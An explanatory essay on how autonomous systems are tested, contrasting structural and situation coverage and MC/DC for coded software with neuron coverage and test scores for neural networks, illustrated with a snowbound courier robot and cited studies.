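# Testing autonomous systems: why confidence in learned components differs from confidence in coded behaviour

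## Two ways of asking whether a system has been tested enough

An autonomous system is a machine that acts without a person controlling it from moment to moment, such as a driverless car, a survey drone or a robot that carries parcels. Engineers test such a machine by running it, or its software in a simulator, under chosen conditions and checking what it does. They cannot try every condition, so whoever approves the machine has to infer from the tested cases how it will behave in the others.

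The form of that argument depends on where the behaviour comes from. Coded behaviour follows explicit instructions written by programmers, such as "if the road is icy, halve the speed". The behaviour of a learned component, usually a neural network, depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure has fitted to a large set of examples. A driverless car usually has both. A network may pick out pedestrians in the camera image, while ordinary code turns a braking decision into a signal to the wheels.

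### A courier robot in the snow

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, imagine a robot whose software handles dry, wet and icy weather differently. Its testers try it in all three, which covers every kind of weather the software distinguishes. If each kind has its own branch (a path the program can take at a decision point), the tests also run all of those branches. But the robot has no sensible plan for snow, and the test results don't reveal this.

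The paper opens with a story of how this could end. A courier robot is driving on a fast road on a cold day, scanning for ice, when cars crash ahead of it. It plans a route onto the grass that will stop it just short of a crowd of children, and it adjusts its driving for grass as it leaves the road. But the grass is covered in snow, so the wheels lock and the robot slides towards the children, who have a sledge with them.

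Two questions were open before that drive: whether the tests had exercised every part of the program, and whether they had put the robot into every kind of circumstance that matters. Engineers use the word "coverage" for answers to both. Coverage is the share of a list that the tests have reached, so its meaning depends heavily on what the list contains. For structural coverage, the list contains parts of the program, such as statements, branches and conditions. Aviation relies on a demanding form called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For situation coverage, the list contains external circumstances. Alexander and colleagues use "situation" to include terrain, weather, other road users and the robot's own task, as well as how these develop while the robot acts, since each of its moves changes what it faces next.

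The courier's tests can reach 100 percent structural coverage and the courier can still slide into the children, because structural coverage measures how much of the existing program the tests ran, and the program has no rule for snow.

Verification and validation describe the same gap in terms of requirements. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is right for the world the system will work in. If nobody wrote "must handle snow" into the courier's requirements, the robot may pass verification, and tests derived from those requirements will leave out snow too. Testers may also have made the same assumptions about winter as the programmers. Alexander and colleagues suggest that testers list the elements of the environment separately and generate situations from the list. Because this is an indirect way of writing tests,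 testers are less likely to repeat the programmers' mistakes. This seems plausible, though Alexander and colleagues support it with reasoning and a worked example, not an experiment.

### The conditions of use

To say which circumstances matter, engineers first need a description of where the system is supposed to work, called the operational design domain (ODD). According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, draft UN rules for automated driving required manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet. A UN vehicle standards forum adopted the rules in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported.

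Writing an ODD would have forced somebody to decide whether the domain included snow. If it did, the testers would need to test the robot in snow; otherwise, the robot would need a way to detect snow and stop. An ODD that mentions only dry, wet and icy roads repeats the original mistake of leaving snow out.

The ODD specifies which conditions can occur, but not how often. For that, testers use an operational profile, which *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) defines as an estimate of the relative frequency of inputs. A courier in Oslo and one in Lisbon could have the same ODD but very different profiles.

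Frequencies matter a great deal for learned components, because engineers usually judge a network by its average score over a set of examples, and that average depends on the mix. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) took a network trained on labelled pictures of pedestrians, for which the developer gave an accuracy of about 0.955, and measured its accuracy again on different selections of pictures. A selection that spread the tests evenly over the combinations of labels gave a clearly different figure. Selections that followed the actual frequency of each label came closer to 0.955, and one that also modelled how labels go together (height with age, for instance) came closer still. The experiment shows that the score depends on the mix of cases as well as the network, but it can't show how well the network does with new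 pedestrians, because all the pictures came from the training data.

If the mix changes between the test and the street, the score may no longer apply. This is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to train or test a component and the data it receives in use. Snow is a distribution shift for a network trained and tested only on bare roads. So is a winter with twice the usual number of icy days, even if the network's earlier data included ice.

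The list of circumstances is also very long. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the US military's advice to its own testers, defines "coverage" as the range of input conditions under which people understand the system. It distinguishes this from code coverage, the degree to which tests execute a program's source code. According to the department, code coverage is an important measure for software components but doesn't necessarily indicate whether anyone has tested the whole autonomous system adequately.

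The department estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios could easily run to "billions to trillions of combinations". It gives no derivation, but a rough calculation produces a similar figure. The guidebook names ten weather factors, from temperature to sun angle, and eight terrain factors, from vegetation to surface hardness. If each of these eighteen factors had only four settings, there would be $4^{18}$ combinations, or about 69 billion, not counting pedestrians, vehicles or enemies. Many of those combinations are impossible or uninteresting, but no testing programme covers more than a small fraction of the rest.

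### The uniformity hypothesis

So every test plan treats some cases as standing in for others. The assumption that permits this is called the uniformity hypothesis. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991) included it in a formal theory of testing, and *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications* (Gaudel and Le Gall, 2008) gives a later version that readers can follow step by step.

The exhaustive test set for a specification contains every test the specification implies, and it is generally infinite. Even if a program passed all of these tests, calling it correct would require some minimal assumptions, for example that it always gives the same output for the same input and has no hidden internal state that affects the result. Gaudel and Le Gall remark that all testing methods rely on assumptions, since an erratic or "diabolic" system could pass a set of tests and fail later.

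Now divide the infinite set into a finite number of groups, $G_1, \dots, G_p$, which between them contain every test. The uniformity hypothesis is that, for each group $G_i$ and any test $t$ in it,

$$\text{the program passes } t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the program passes every test in } G_i.$$

If that holds, one test from each group is enough. A finite number of passes then supports a claim about infinitely many cases, but for the untested cases the claim depends entirely on the hypothesis. Gaudel writes in *Testing can be formal, too* that selecting a finite set of tests amounts to introducing more hypotheses about the program.

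A small example adapted from Gaudel and Le Gall shows how this can go wrong. A program stores a pile of numbers and reports whether a given number is in the pile. Its specification has three rules:

1. No number is in an empty pile.
2. If the number sought is the one on top, the answer is yes.
3. Otherwise, the answer is the same as for the pile without its top number.

With one test per rule, we might look for 0 in an empty pile, for 1 in a pile with 1 on top of 2, and for 1 in a pile with 0 on top of 3. The correct answers are no, yes and no, but a faulty program that only looks at the top number also gives these answers. The group behind the third rule was too coarse, since it put piles with the number further down together with piles that don't contain it at all. Gaudel and Le Gall propose splitting the group using the specification's own rules, according to whether the rest of the pile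 is empty, has the sought number on top, or has another number on top. A test of the second case is to look for 1 in a pile with 0 on top of 1, and the faulty program wrongly answers no. They report that one or two rounds of such splitting usually satisfy test engineers.

Wiesbrock and Großmann describe a test of a car's braking system that divides speed into ranges, one of them from 30 to 80 km/h. Under the uniformity hypothesis, tests at 35 km/h and 72 km/h have the same outcome. Whether they do depends on the brakes and the controller, not on how the ranges are drawn.

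The courier's three kinds of weather are also groups, and splitting them further would not fix their flaw. Gaudel and Le Gall's groups have to contain every test *that the specification implies*, and a specification that leaves out snow implies no tests in snow. A tester could fully satisfy the hypothesis for dry, wet and icy roads and still learn nothing about the drive in the story.

### Where the groups come from

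A uniformity hypothesis needs a justification. Alexander and colleagues argue that a coverage measure is of little value without a theory that explains why its way of dividing up the world is a good one. They suggest that such a theory could draw on past problems with similar systems, an abstract model of how a robot works, or a systematic refinement of the environment from general to particular. They also concede that experiments can expose a measure's limits but cannot practically show that it is adequate for safety-critical systems.

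Testers of conventional programs usually group inputs either by the path they take through the program or by the case in the specification that covers them (Bernot, Bouaziz and Le Gall, 1997). Two inputs that take the same path run the same instructions in the same order, so a mistake in those instructions has a fair chance of showing up with either input. It isn't certain to, because an instruction that divides by $x - 3$ works for every value except 3. Grouping by specification is reasonable because the people who wrote it believed that the cases they put under one rule called for the same kind of treatment.

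Neither the code nor the specification helps much in testing a learned component. A typical image network puts every picture through essentially the same sequence of multiplications and additions, so sorting pictures by their path through the code puts nearly all of them into one group. This is because a neural network's behaviour depends on connections formed from large volumes of input, not on written logic and decisions, according to *Autonomous Systems*, a page from the US standards institute NIST. Wiesbrock and Großmann point out that nobody can specify rules comprehensive enough to settle how the system should behave in road scenes, which is why engineers turned to learning.

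Testers need a reason to treat an untested case like a tested one. For code, that reason starts with the program's paths and requirements, and testers can ask which untested cases it covers. Learned components need a different reason, and it is much less clear what that would be.

Wiesbrock and Großmann propose weakening the hypothesis to assume that every case within a group has the same *probability* of failure, rather than the same outcome. This suits a component that makes occasional mistakes even on familiar material, but one test per group is no longer enough, because a single pass is little evidence about a probability. For a claimed failure rate of 5 percent, give or take half a percentage point, they calculate that a single group needs at least 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures, even with fairly lenient settings for the risk of a wrong verdict.

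The weaker hypothesis can also be false. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vision component that triggers a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. A tester who grouped street scenes by weather, lighting and the presence of a stop sign would put scenes with and without a red van in the same group, even though the component would fail at very different rates on them. The tester would have chosen properties that matter to drivers and missed the one the network uses.

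### A difference of degree

The courier is evidence that code is not always safe to trust, since its three treatments for weather could be entirely ordinary code. Coded systems fail in circumstances that nobody specified, and they did so long before anyone put a neural network in a vehicle. The Department of Defense says that problems of test adequacy and coverage are not unique to autonomous systems, but that autonomy makes them far harder, partly because a human operator used to observe the conditions and adjust. It also warns that large, complex software can be nearly impossible to analyse comprehensively even without machine learning. A few million lines of code, written by hundreds of people over twenty years, may have paths and requirements that could be surveyed in principle but not in practice.

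An engineer gets more help from source code than from a trained network. Someone reading the courier's code can see that it handles three kinds of weather and ask about a fourth. A network trained on dry, wet and icy roads contains no such list to read. It may handle snow quite well, since networks often respond sensibly to inputs a little outside their training data, but somebody has to think of snow and test it to find out. If the code lacks a rule for snow, programmers can add one and leave the other rules alone, and most of the earlier test results will still apply. Wiesbrock and Großmann list repair among the main differences between the two kinds of system, since programmers can correct a particular bug in code, whereas a network generally has to be retrained, which can change the weights that all its other behaviour depends on.

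## Confidence from coverage of code

Engineers can list the parts of an ordinary program, so they can count how many of those parts their tests have run. Aviation authorities expect these counts before they approve flight software. But the counts come at the end of a longer procedure, and much of people's trust in coded behaviour comes from the earlier steps.

### Four tests instead of eight

Suppose the courier robot's code has a rule to brake if the robot is moving and something is in its path, or if somebody has pressed the stop button. Programmers call the whole "if" clause a decision and its three yes-or-no parts conditions. If A stands for "moving", B for "something in the path" and C for "button pressed", the decision is "(A and B) or C". In the test TTF, A and B are true and C is false.

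Statement coverage is the share of the program's instructions that the tests have run. For this rule, TTF alone achieves 100 percent, because it makes the decision true and the robot brakes. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide, quotes the software engineer Glenford Myers, who called statement coverage "so weak that it is generally considered useless".

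Branch coverage, which aviation engineers call decision coverage, also requires a test in which the decision is false. TTF and FTF together achieve branch coverage. But a program that braked whenever the robot was moving, regardless of the path and the button, would pass both tests.

Testing every combination of conditions would expose any error in the logic, but $n$ conditions need $2^n$ tests. The three conditions here need only eight. However, Hayhurst and colleagues list two decisions with 36 or more conditions in software from five airborne systems of the mid-1990s. Thirty-six conditions have about 69 billion combinations, and testing them all at a hundred tests a second would take nearly 22 years.

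MC/DC, the criterion that aviation relies on, is a compromise. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed, which generally takes at least $n + 1$ tests. For the braking rule, four are enough:

| Test | A: moving | B: something in path | C: button pressed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | brake |
| FTF | false | true | false | don't brake |
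| TFF | true | false | false | don't brake |
| TFT | true | false | true | brake |

Tests TTF and FTF differ only in condition A, whether the robot is moving, and they give different results, so this pair shows that A can change the result on its own. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C. With this method, a decision with 36 conditions would need 37 tests instead of the 69 billion required to test every combination.

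Four tests leave four of the eight combinations untried, so any rule that agrees with the correct one on those four tests will pass. There are $2^4 = 16$ such rules, and fifteen of them are wrong. Most are too odd for a programmer to write by accident, but misplacing brackets is a common mistake, and "A and (B or C)" passes all four tests. With that rule, the stop button does nothing while the robot is standing still. Another easy mistake is to write "exclusive or" (one or the other, but not both) instead of "or". The robot then fails to brake if somebody presses the button just as a child steps in front of it. Either faulty program would still achieve full MC/DC with these tests.

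A different choice of four tests would have exposed the bracket error. FTF and FTT also isolate the button, and in FTT the robot is standing still. To tell "or" from "exclusive or", testers need a case in which both sides are true. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that MC/DC doesn't require such a case, though they think it is worth considering.

The figure also depends on how the programmer lays out the code. Suppose one line computes "danger" as "A and B", and the next brakes on "danger or C". The logic is the same, but three tests (TTF, FTT and TFF) now give full MC/DC for each line separately. These tests don't show that braking depends on whether the robot is moving, because it is moving in TTF and TFF, and in FTT the button alone is enough to make it brake. Hayhurst and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a similar pair of programs.

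### Requirements first, coverage second

Developers of airborne software in the United States and Europe follow the guidance document DO-178C. Hayhurst and colleagues describe its predecessor, DO-178B, which assigns software to levels according to a safety assessment. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, requires statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. Level B requires only the first two, and level C only statement coverage. Goodloe, in the NASA overview *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, confirms that DO-178C still requires MC/DC for the most critical software.

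Testers are supposed to write tests from the requirements, not to reach these coverage figures. The tests include abnormal inputs, and the expected results also come from the requirements. Testers measure how much of the code the tests ran only after checking that every requirement has adequate tests.

Tests can miss code for several reasons, and each calls for a different repair. The testers may have overlooked a case that a requirement covers, so they add a test for it. The programmers may have needed behaviour that nobody wrote down, so the engineers document the missing requirement and then test it. Or the code may serve no requirement at all. Suppose a programmer left in a branch used in factory trials to disable the courier's stop button. Tests based on the requirements would be unlikely to trigger it, so it could stay inactive until something in the street set it off. A coverage report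 would list the branch as code that never ran.

Writing a test by looking at the unexecuted branch would be quicker, but it doesn't count, for reasons given in an official clarification of DO-178B that Hayhurst and colleagues quote. A tester who starts from the code tends to accept whatever it does as correct, and can't discover a requirement that the programmers forgot to implement, because there is no code for it. If the courier's requirements mentioned snow and its program did not, only tests written from the requirements would reveal the omission.

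The coverage figure is meaningful because the work is done in this order. Requirements-based tests give evidence that the program does what its developers intended, and coverage adds evidence that it does little else.

### From a hazard to a line of code

Goodloe describes the longer process that includes these tests. Engineers collect the functional requirements and analyse safety to identify hazards and ways parts could fail. They use both to derive a specification, then an architecture and a design, and finally code. At each step they have to show which earlier item the new one comes from, a requirement called traceability.

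One hazard might be that the courier robot keeps moving when somebody needs it to stop. The engineers therefore require that pressing the stop button always applies the brakes. The design assigns this to a braking module, and a programmer writes its condition as "(A and B) or C". A tester presses the button with the path clear, and a reviewer compares the result with the requirement. Another engineer can trace the records from the requirements to find any that lack code or a test, and from the code to find lines that no requirement calls for.

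The chain also gives engineers a better reason to treat inputs on the same path alike. This is because a reviewer has checked that the instructions those inputs share implement a requirement, and a test has shown them doing so. Aviation programmers strengthen this argument by following conservative coding rules. According to Goodloe, these rules limit unpredictable behaviour and forbid techniques such as recursion, in which a routine calls itself, so that engineers can bound the memory and other resources a program uses.

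Each link can still fail. Reviewers can miss errors, requirements can be incomplete, and the compiler can add machine code that has no counterpart in the source code. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by the testing expert Boris Beizer that tests which run every source statement might run 75 percent or less of the machine-level statements. For level A, engineers therefore have to separately verify any machine code that they can't trace to the source.

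### Whether high coverage means good tests

Tests can't reveal a fault in code they never run, so low coverage is a bad sign, but high coverage is much less clearly a good one.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined five open-source Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random sets from the developers' own tests, in fixed sizes starting with 3, 10 and 30 tests. They judged each set by mutation testing, in which a tool makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small deliberate error such as a changed constant or a reversed condition. A set's score is the share of faulty copies that it detects.

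When Inozemtseva and Holmes pooled test sets of all sizes, higher coverage went with a higher score, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. A correlation of 1 means that coverage and score rank the test sets in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated. But larger sets cover more code and detect more errors. When they compared only sets of equal size, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero for Joda Time, a library for handling dates. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the set and the type of coverage. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted the score hardly any better than statement coverage.

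Inozemtseva and Holmes infer that aviation's MC/DC requirement may add cost without necessarily adding quality, but their data aren't enough to support this. They measured a related criterion, which calls for every combination of conditions, rather than MC/DC itself. Even the developers' complete test sets achieved only 9 to 70 percent of that criterion, whereas Level A software must reach 100 percent of MC/DC. Some earlier studies had found that coverage matters only when it is very high, and Inozemtseva and Holmes concede that they could have missed such an effect. They also recommend using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program, which is close to how DO-178C uses it.

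Holding suite size constant tests whether coverage itself predicts fault detection, which isn't quite what a regulator needs to know. If a coverage rule makes engineers write more tests, they may find more faults even if coverage has no predictive power of its own. A study by Gopinath and colleagues, which Inozemtseva and Holmes summarise, also provides contrary evidence. Across about 200 test suites from different projects, coverage correlated with fault detection, and accounting for suite size didn't improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes reply that size and coverage are so closely related that the analysis may have been unable to separate them.

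Baker and Habli ran an experiment closer to aviation practice, applying mutation testing to two airborne systems written in restricted versions of C and Ada. Both systems had test suites that already met the coverage requirements for certification and had passed a manual review, but the planted errors still exposed deficiencies in the tests. Alexander and colleagues cite this result, and a similar challenge to MC/DC by Hadley and Clark, as showing the limits of coverage criteria. An undetected planted error doesn't mean that the flight software was faulty, only that the approved tests would have missed that mistake if a programmer had made it, much as the four braking tests missed the misplaced brackets.

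Automatic test generation adds another difficulty, because a tool can now generate inputs until it hits a coverage target. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Gay, Staats and colleagues call this tempting but argue that satisfying the criterion is not enough. Alexander and colleagues likewise distrust tests that a computer generates with coverage as its only guide, but they see value in using coverage to check tests that people designed for other reasons, because it can reveal something those people missed.

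In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, something is required to happen when a number $x$ is at most 5,000. The inputs −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy MC/DC because they make the condition true and false, but a program whose limit was wrongly set to 500 would also pass. Someone who had read the requirement would probably try 5,000 and 5,001, but a test generator that only had to make the condition true once and false once would not need to. Even those two values would miss a program that responded *only* to 5,000, so the tester needs a third value, such as 4,999.

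### A weak argument in strong company

Alexander and colleagues call the explicit rationale for trusting MC/DC in a safety-critical role "extremely flimsy". They still think DO-178C is right to require it, because nobody relies on it alone. A hazard analysis may uncover a missing requirement that no coverage figure would reveal, and backup systems can limit the harm from some faults that every test missed.

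This defence is reasonable, but it makes the contribution of MC/DC hard to measure. Goodloe credits civil aviation with an exemplary safety record, which is good evidence for the whole practice. But the most critical programs get MC/DC along with everything else, so the record can't show how much worse safety would be with branch coverage instead. Hayhurst and colleagues tabulate roughly 20,000 logical expressions from the five airborne systems. More than 16,000 of these had a single condition, and for those MC/DC adds nothing to branch coverage, so its extra value has to come from the remaining fifth.

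In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report an industry survey in which many developers called the coverage requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. Kuhn (2024), in *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?*, puts testing and verification of all kinds at 88 percent of the cost of life-critical aviation software, compared with about half for consumer software. Hayhurst and colleagues' reason for relying on coverage despite the cost is that nobody has found an objective measure of software quality, and testers need some way to decide when to stop.

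### Dark signals and hummingbirds

Hayhurst and colleagues mention two ways to program a requirement to monitor a traffic light. One program reports red when the red lamp is on, and the other when neither the green nor the yellow lamp is on. They describe the two as equivalent, which is true while exactly one lamp is on. In a power cut, however, only the program that checks green and yellow reports a red light. Three tests, one with each lamp on, give either program full MC/DC, but none of them includes a dark signal.

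If the tests pass with full coverage and complete traceability, an engineer can conclude that each condition has had its proper effect at least once and that the program probably contains little code that nobody asked for. This evidence also gives the engineer reason, though not proof, to expect the program to handle similar inputs on the same paths correctly. It supports no conclusion about the dark signal unless someone wrote a requirement for it.

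With a learned component, the link between requirements and code breaks before anyone measures coverage. Goodloe takes the example of a network that sorts pictures of birds and asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird. Developers can't say which requirement a particular weight implements, and no line of code contains the decision that a bird is a hummingbird. Nearly every picture takes the same path through the code, so a few may be enough to run every line, even if none shows a hummingbird.

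## Experiments with structural coverage and test scores of neural networks

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. In many networks it then applies a rule called ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero. The slides *testing DNN* write this calculation as a program, which in simplified form looks like this:

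```
total = bias
for each neuron h in the previous layer:
    total = total + weight[h] * value[h]
value = 0
if total > 0:
    value = total
```

The computer repeats these lines for every neuron. Almost any picture makes some totals positive and others negative, so one picture usually covers both branches of the only "if". If someone replaced all the courier robot's trained weights with random numbers, the robot could no longer recognise a child, but the same picture would still cover all the code.

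### No requirement for a weight

Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, argue that none of the properties that make coverage informative for ordinary code hold for neural networks. A network's requirements are incomplete, engineers can't break them down far enough to code against, the link between its structure and its behaviour is indirect and poorly understood, and the activity of single neurons can be hard to measure on optimised hardware. An engineer could break "detect children near the road" down into detecting children on foot, on sledges and at dusk, but no further breakdown would give the value of a particular weight. Training adjusts all the weights together, and any one of them may affect how the robot responds to children, lamp posts and everything else.

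Testers also lose the guidance a coverage report normally gives. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl ask what it means for a neuron to be uncovered and what anyone should do about it.

MC/DC doesn't help either. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) write that achieving full MC/DC on a network is either trivial or intractable, depending on the type of neuron. They give no derivation, but the reason is fairly easy to reconstruct. Some networks use a smooth function called tanh instead of ReLU. It maps every total into the range from −1 to 1 with the same formula, so the program contains no decisions that depend on the data, and any test gives full coverage.

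A ReLU neuron is either on (its total input is positive) or off, so engineers could treat each neuron as a separate decision. They would then have to find inputs that switch each neuron while the others stay as they are, or prove that no such inputs exist. This is hard because each neuron depends on all the layers before it. A network with $n$ such neurons has up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, which is a 144-digit number even for a small network of 478 neurons.

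### Counting neurons instead of lines

In 2017 the developers of a testing tool called DeepXplore proposed making a list of neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates, meaning that the neuron's output exceeds a chosen threshold $t$. If $N$ is the set of neurons and $T$ the set of tests, then

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{output}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

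Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, describe how DeepXplore alters ordinary images, using neuron coverage to guide the search, and keeps an altered image if it fools at least one of several similarly trained networks. DeepXplore's developers found that neuron coverage was a better measure than code coverage, and that raising neuron coverage tended to make the test images differ more from one another.

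Structural coverage for neural networks is based on an analogy with code testing, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still uses this analogy. The more statements a program's tests run, the more likely they are to find a problem, so, by analogy, a network's tests should exercise as much of its neurons' activity as possible.

Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy network that makes this easy to check. It has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. Neurons 1 to 3 form the first hidden layer and neurons 4 to 6 the second. Their outputs for three different inputs are:

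| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, the input (0, 1) activates four of the six neurons, so neuron coverage is 67 percent. Adding (0, −1) activates the other two and brings coverage to 100 percent. Sun and colleagues point out that a few inputs can also achieve full neuron coverage in real networks. Coverage also depends on the type of neuron. Byun and colleagues note that if a network uses the sigmoid function, whose output is always above 0, a single input gives nearly 100 percent coverage. A network with tanh neurons would score much lower on the same test, even if it performed equally well.

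Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to create a stricter criterion. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons that feed into it as its conditions. Their closest equivalent to MC/DC, sign-sign coverage, requires two inputs. Changing from one to the other must switch a condition neuron and its decision neuron on or off, without switching any other neuron in the condition neuron's layer. They add three variants in which a large change in a neuron's value can replace one or both switches.

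Sign-sign coverage doesn't isolate the effect of one neuron as ordinary MC/DC isolates the effect of one condition. In MC/DC the other conditions stay fixed, since they can only be true or false, but a neuron's output can change a great deal without crossing zero. Sun and colleagues say the last two inputs in the table cover the effect of neuron 1 on neuron 4, because both neurons are on for (0.1, 0) and off for (0, −1). Neuron 4's total is twice the output of neuron 1, minus seven times that of neuron 2, plus that of neuron 3. It falls from 0.8 to −14, and the −14 comes entirely from neuron 2, whose output rises from 0 to 2, so these inputs don't seem to show the effect of neuron 1. Sun and colleagues treat neuron 2 as unchanged because they count a total of exactly zero as on. Without that convention the problem would remain, because a rise from 0.01 to 2 wouldn't count as a switch either.

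Sun and colleagues tried their criteria on ten small networks that classify handwritten digits, each at least 97 percent accurate. For the first network, their tool reached 99.7 percent sign-sign coverage, and 18.9 percent of the test pairs were adversarial examples, which are nearly identical inputs that the network labels differently. For the next three networks, the share was between 7 and 10 percent. On a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, coverage exceeded 90 percent and about 84 percent of the generated tests were adversarial. The tool clearly finds such faults, but it looked for digit pairs as close together as possible and began its search on the photographs with a standard attack method. We therefore can't tell from these results how much the coverage criterion itself contributed.

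### Whether coverage tracks faults

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the faults reported in earlier work to the adversarial search, not to high coverage. Structural coverage criteria divide a space into small cells. In the paper's preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were found throughout that space, while natural examples were very sparse there.

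Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the connection on a larger scale. They used eight networks, with between 478 and 563,210 neurons, that read digits, classified photographs or steered a car from camera images. To make the networks go wrong, they altered images with two standard attack algorithms. They added a term to each algorithm that favoured images that spread activity over more neurons, which raised coverage. They generated 2,095 test suites in this way, with more than 200,000 images in total.

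Neuron coverage was a poor guide to which test suites caused more mistakes. It had a strong positive correlation with successful attacks in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative one in 33. Coverage also correlated negatively with how natural the images were in 44 of 64 results.

This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating attacks. It is weaker evidence about photographs that a courier company collects in the street, because an attack algorithm generated every test suite in the experiment. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation but say they don't claim that neuron coverage is useless.

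High-coverage tests don't necessarily make good training material. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests from a coverage-driven tool. The quality of the networks didn't rise with the coverage, and the tool was less effective than an ordinary attack that ignored coverage.

### Newer measures and language models

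One response was to choose the neurons more carefully. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, observe that a neuron can add to coverage while supporting the wrong answer. They select the neurons that contribute most to a network's decisions, sort each neuron's outputs into clusters, and measure the share of cluster combinations that the tests reach. Other tools measure a whole layer at once. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes one, TensorFuzz, that groups similar patterns of activity in a layer and counts the groups.

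In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, a measure based on how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) question whether it is a coverage measure, since adding tests can reduce the variance. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

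To fix this, Yuan and colleagues ignore any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the value is 62.5, but if 10 and −10 come first, the value stays at 100. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that order alone could lower the measure by up to 10.42 percent. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to determine what share they have covered or when to stop.

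Most of this work concerned image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models, including GPT-2, BERT and a version of Llama. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to letters or words. One set of altered texts left the model's answers unchanged, and an equally large set made the answers wrong. A measure that responds to faults should rise much more with the second set.

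The average difference between the coverage increases from harmful and harmless changes was only about 0.3 percentage points (Ren and colleagues report both 0.32 and 0.28). One of the measures counts neurons whose output exceeds anything seen in training. For models of the same type as GPT-2, harmless changes raised it by 21.8 points and harmful ones by 22.6. Many of these small differences were statistically significant, and plain neuron coverage with a high threshold separated the two better on the same models, rising by 4.1 points for harmful changes and 1.9 for harmless ones. Still, a tester who saw coverage rise could infer little more than that the new texts were unfamiliar. This makes earlier evidence harder to interpret, including that of Gerasimou and colleagues, who supported their measure by showing that adversarial examples changed its value.

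Coverage measures can be useful simply because they respond to unfamiliar inputs. Ren and colleagues found that coverage reflected how varied the texts were in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly they represented the categories in 30 of 33. Ashmore and Banks conclude that current measures can't provide the confidence that coverage provides for ordinary code. But they suggest using them to compare training data with test data, to decide whether collecting more data is worthwhile, or to monitor the running system for unusual activity. For example, if snow activated the courier's neurons in a way that bare roads never had, this monitoring might give a warning even if nobody had anticipated snow.

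This seems to be the most promising use of these measures, though a modest one. There is also little evidence from large models, and the largest in the experiment had 7 billion weights. The measures need access to every neuron and require a lot of computation as networks grow.

### What a test score leaves undetermined

In practice, engineers rely much more on a held-out test score. They set some labelled examples aside, keep them out of training, and count how many the finished network gets right. For $m$ examples $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the score of a network $f$ is

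$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This has a clear advantage over neuron coverage, because it counts actual mistakes. It should match the network's true performance if the test set is large enough and there is no distribution shift, though Byun and colleagues note that nobody knows the true distribution.

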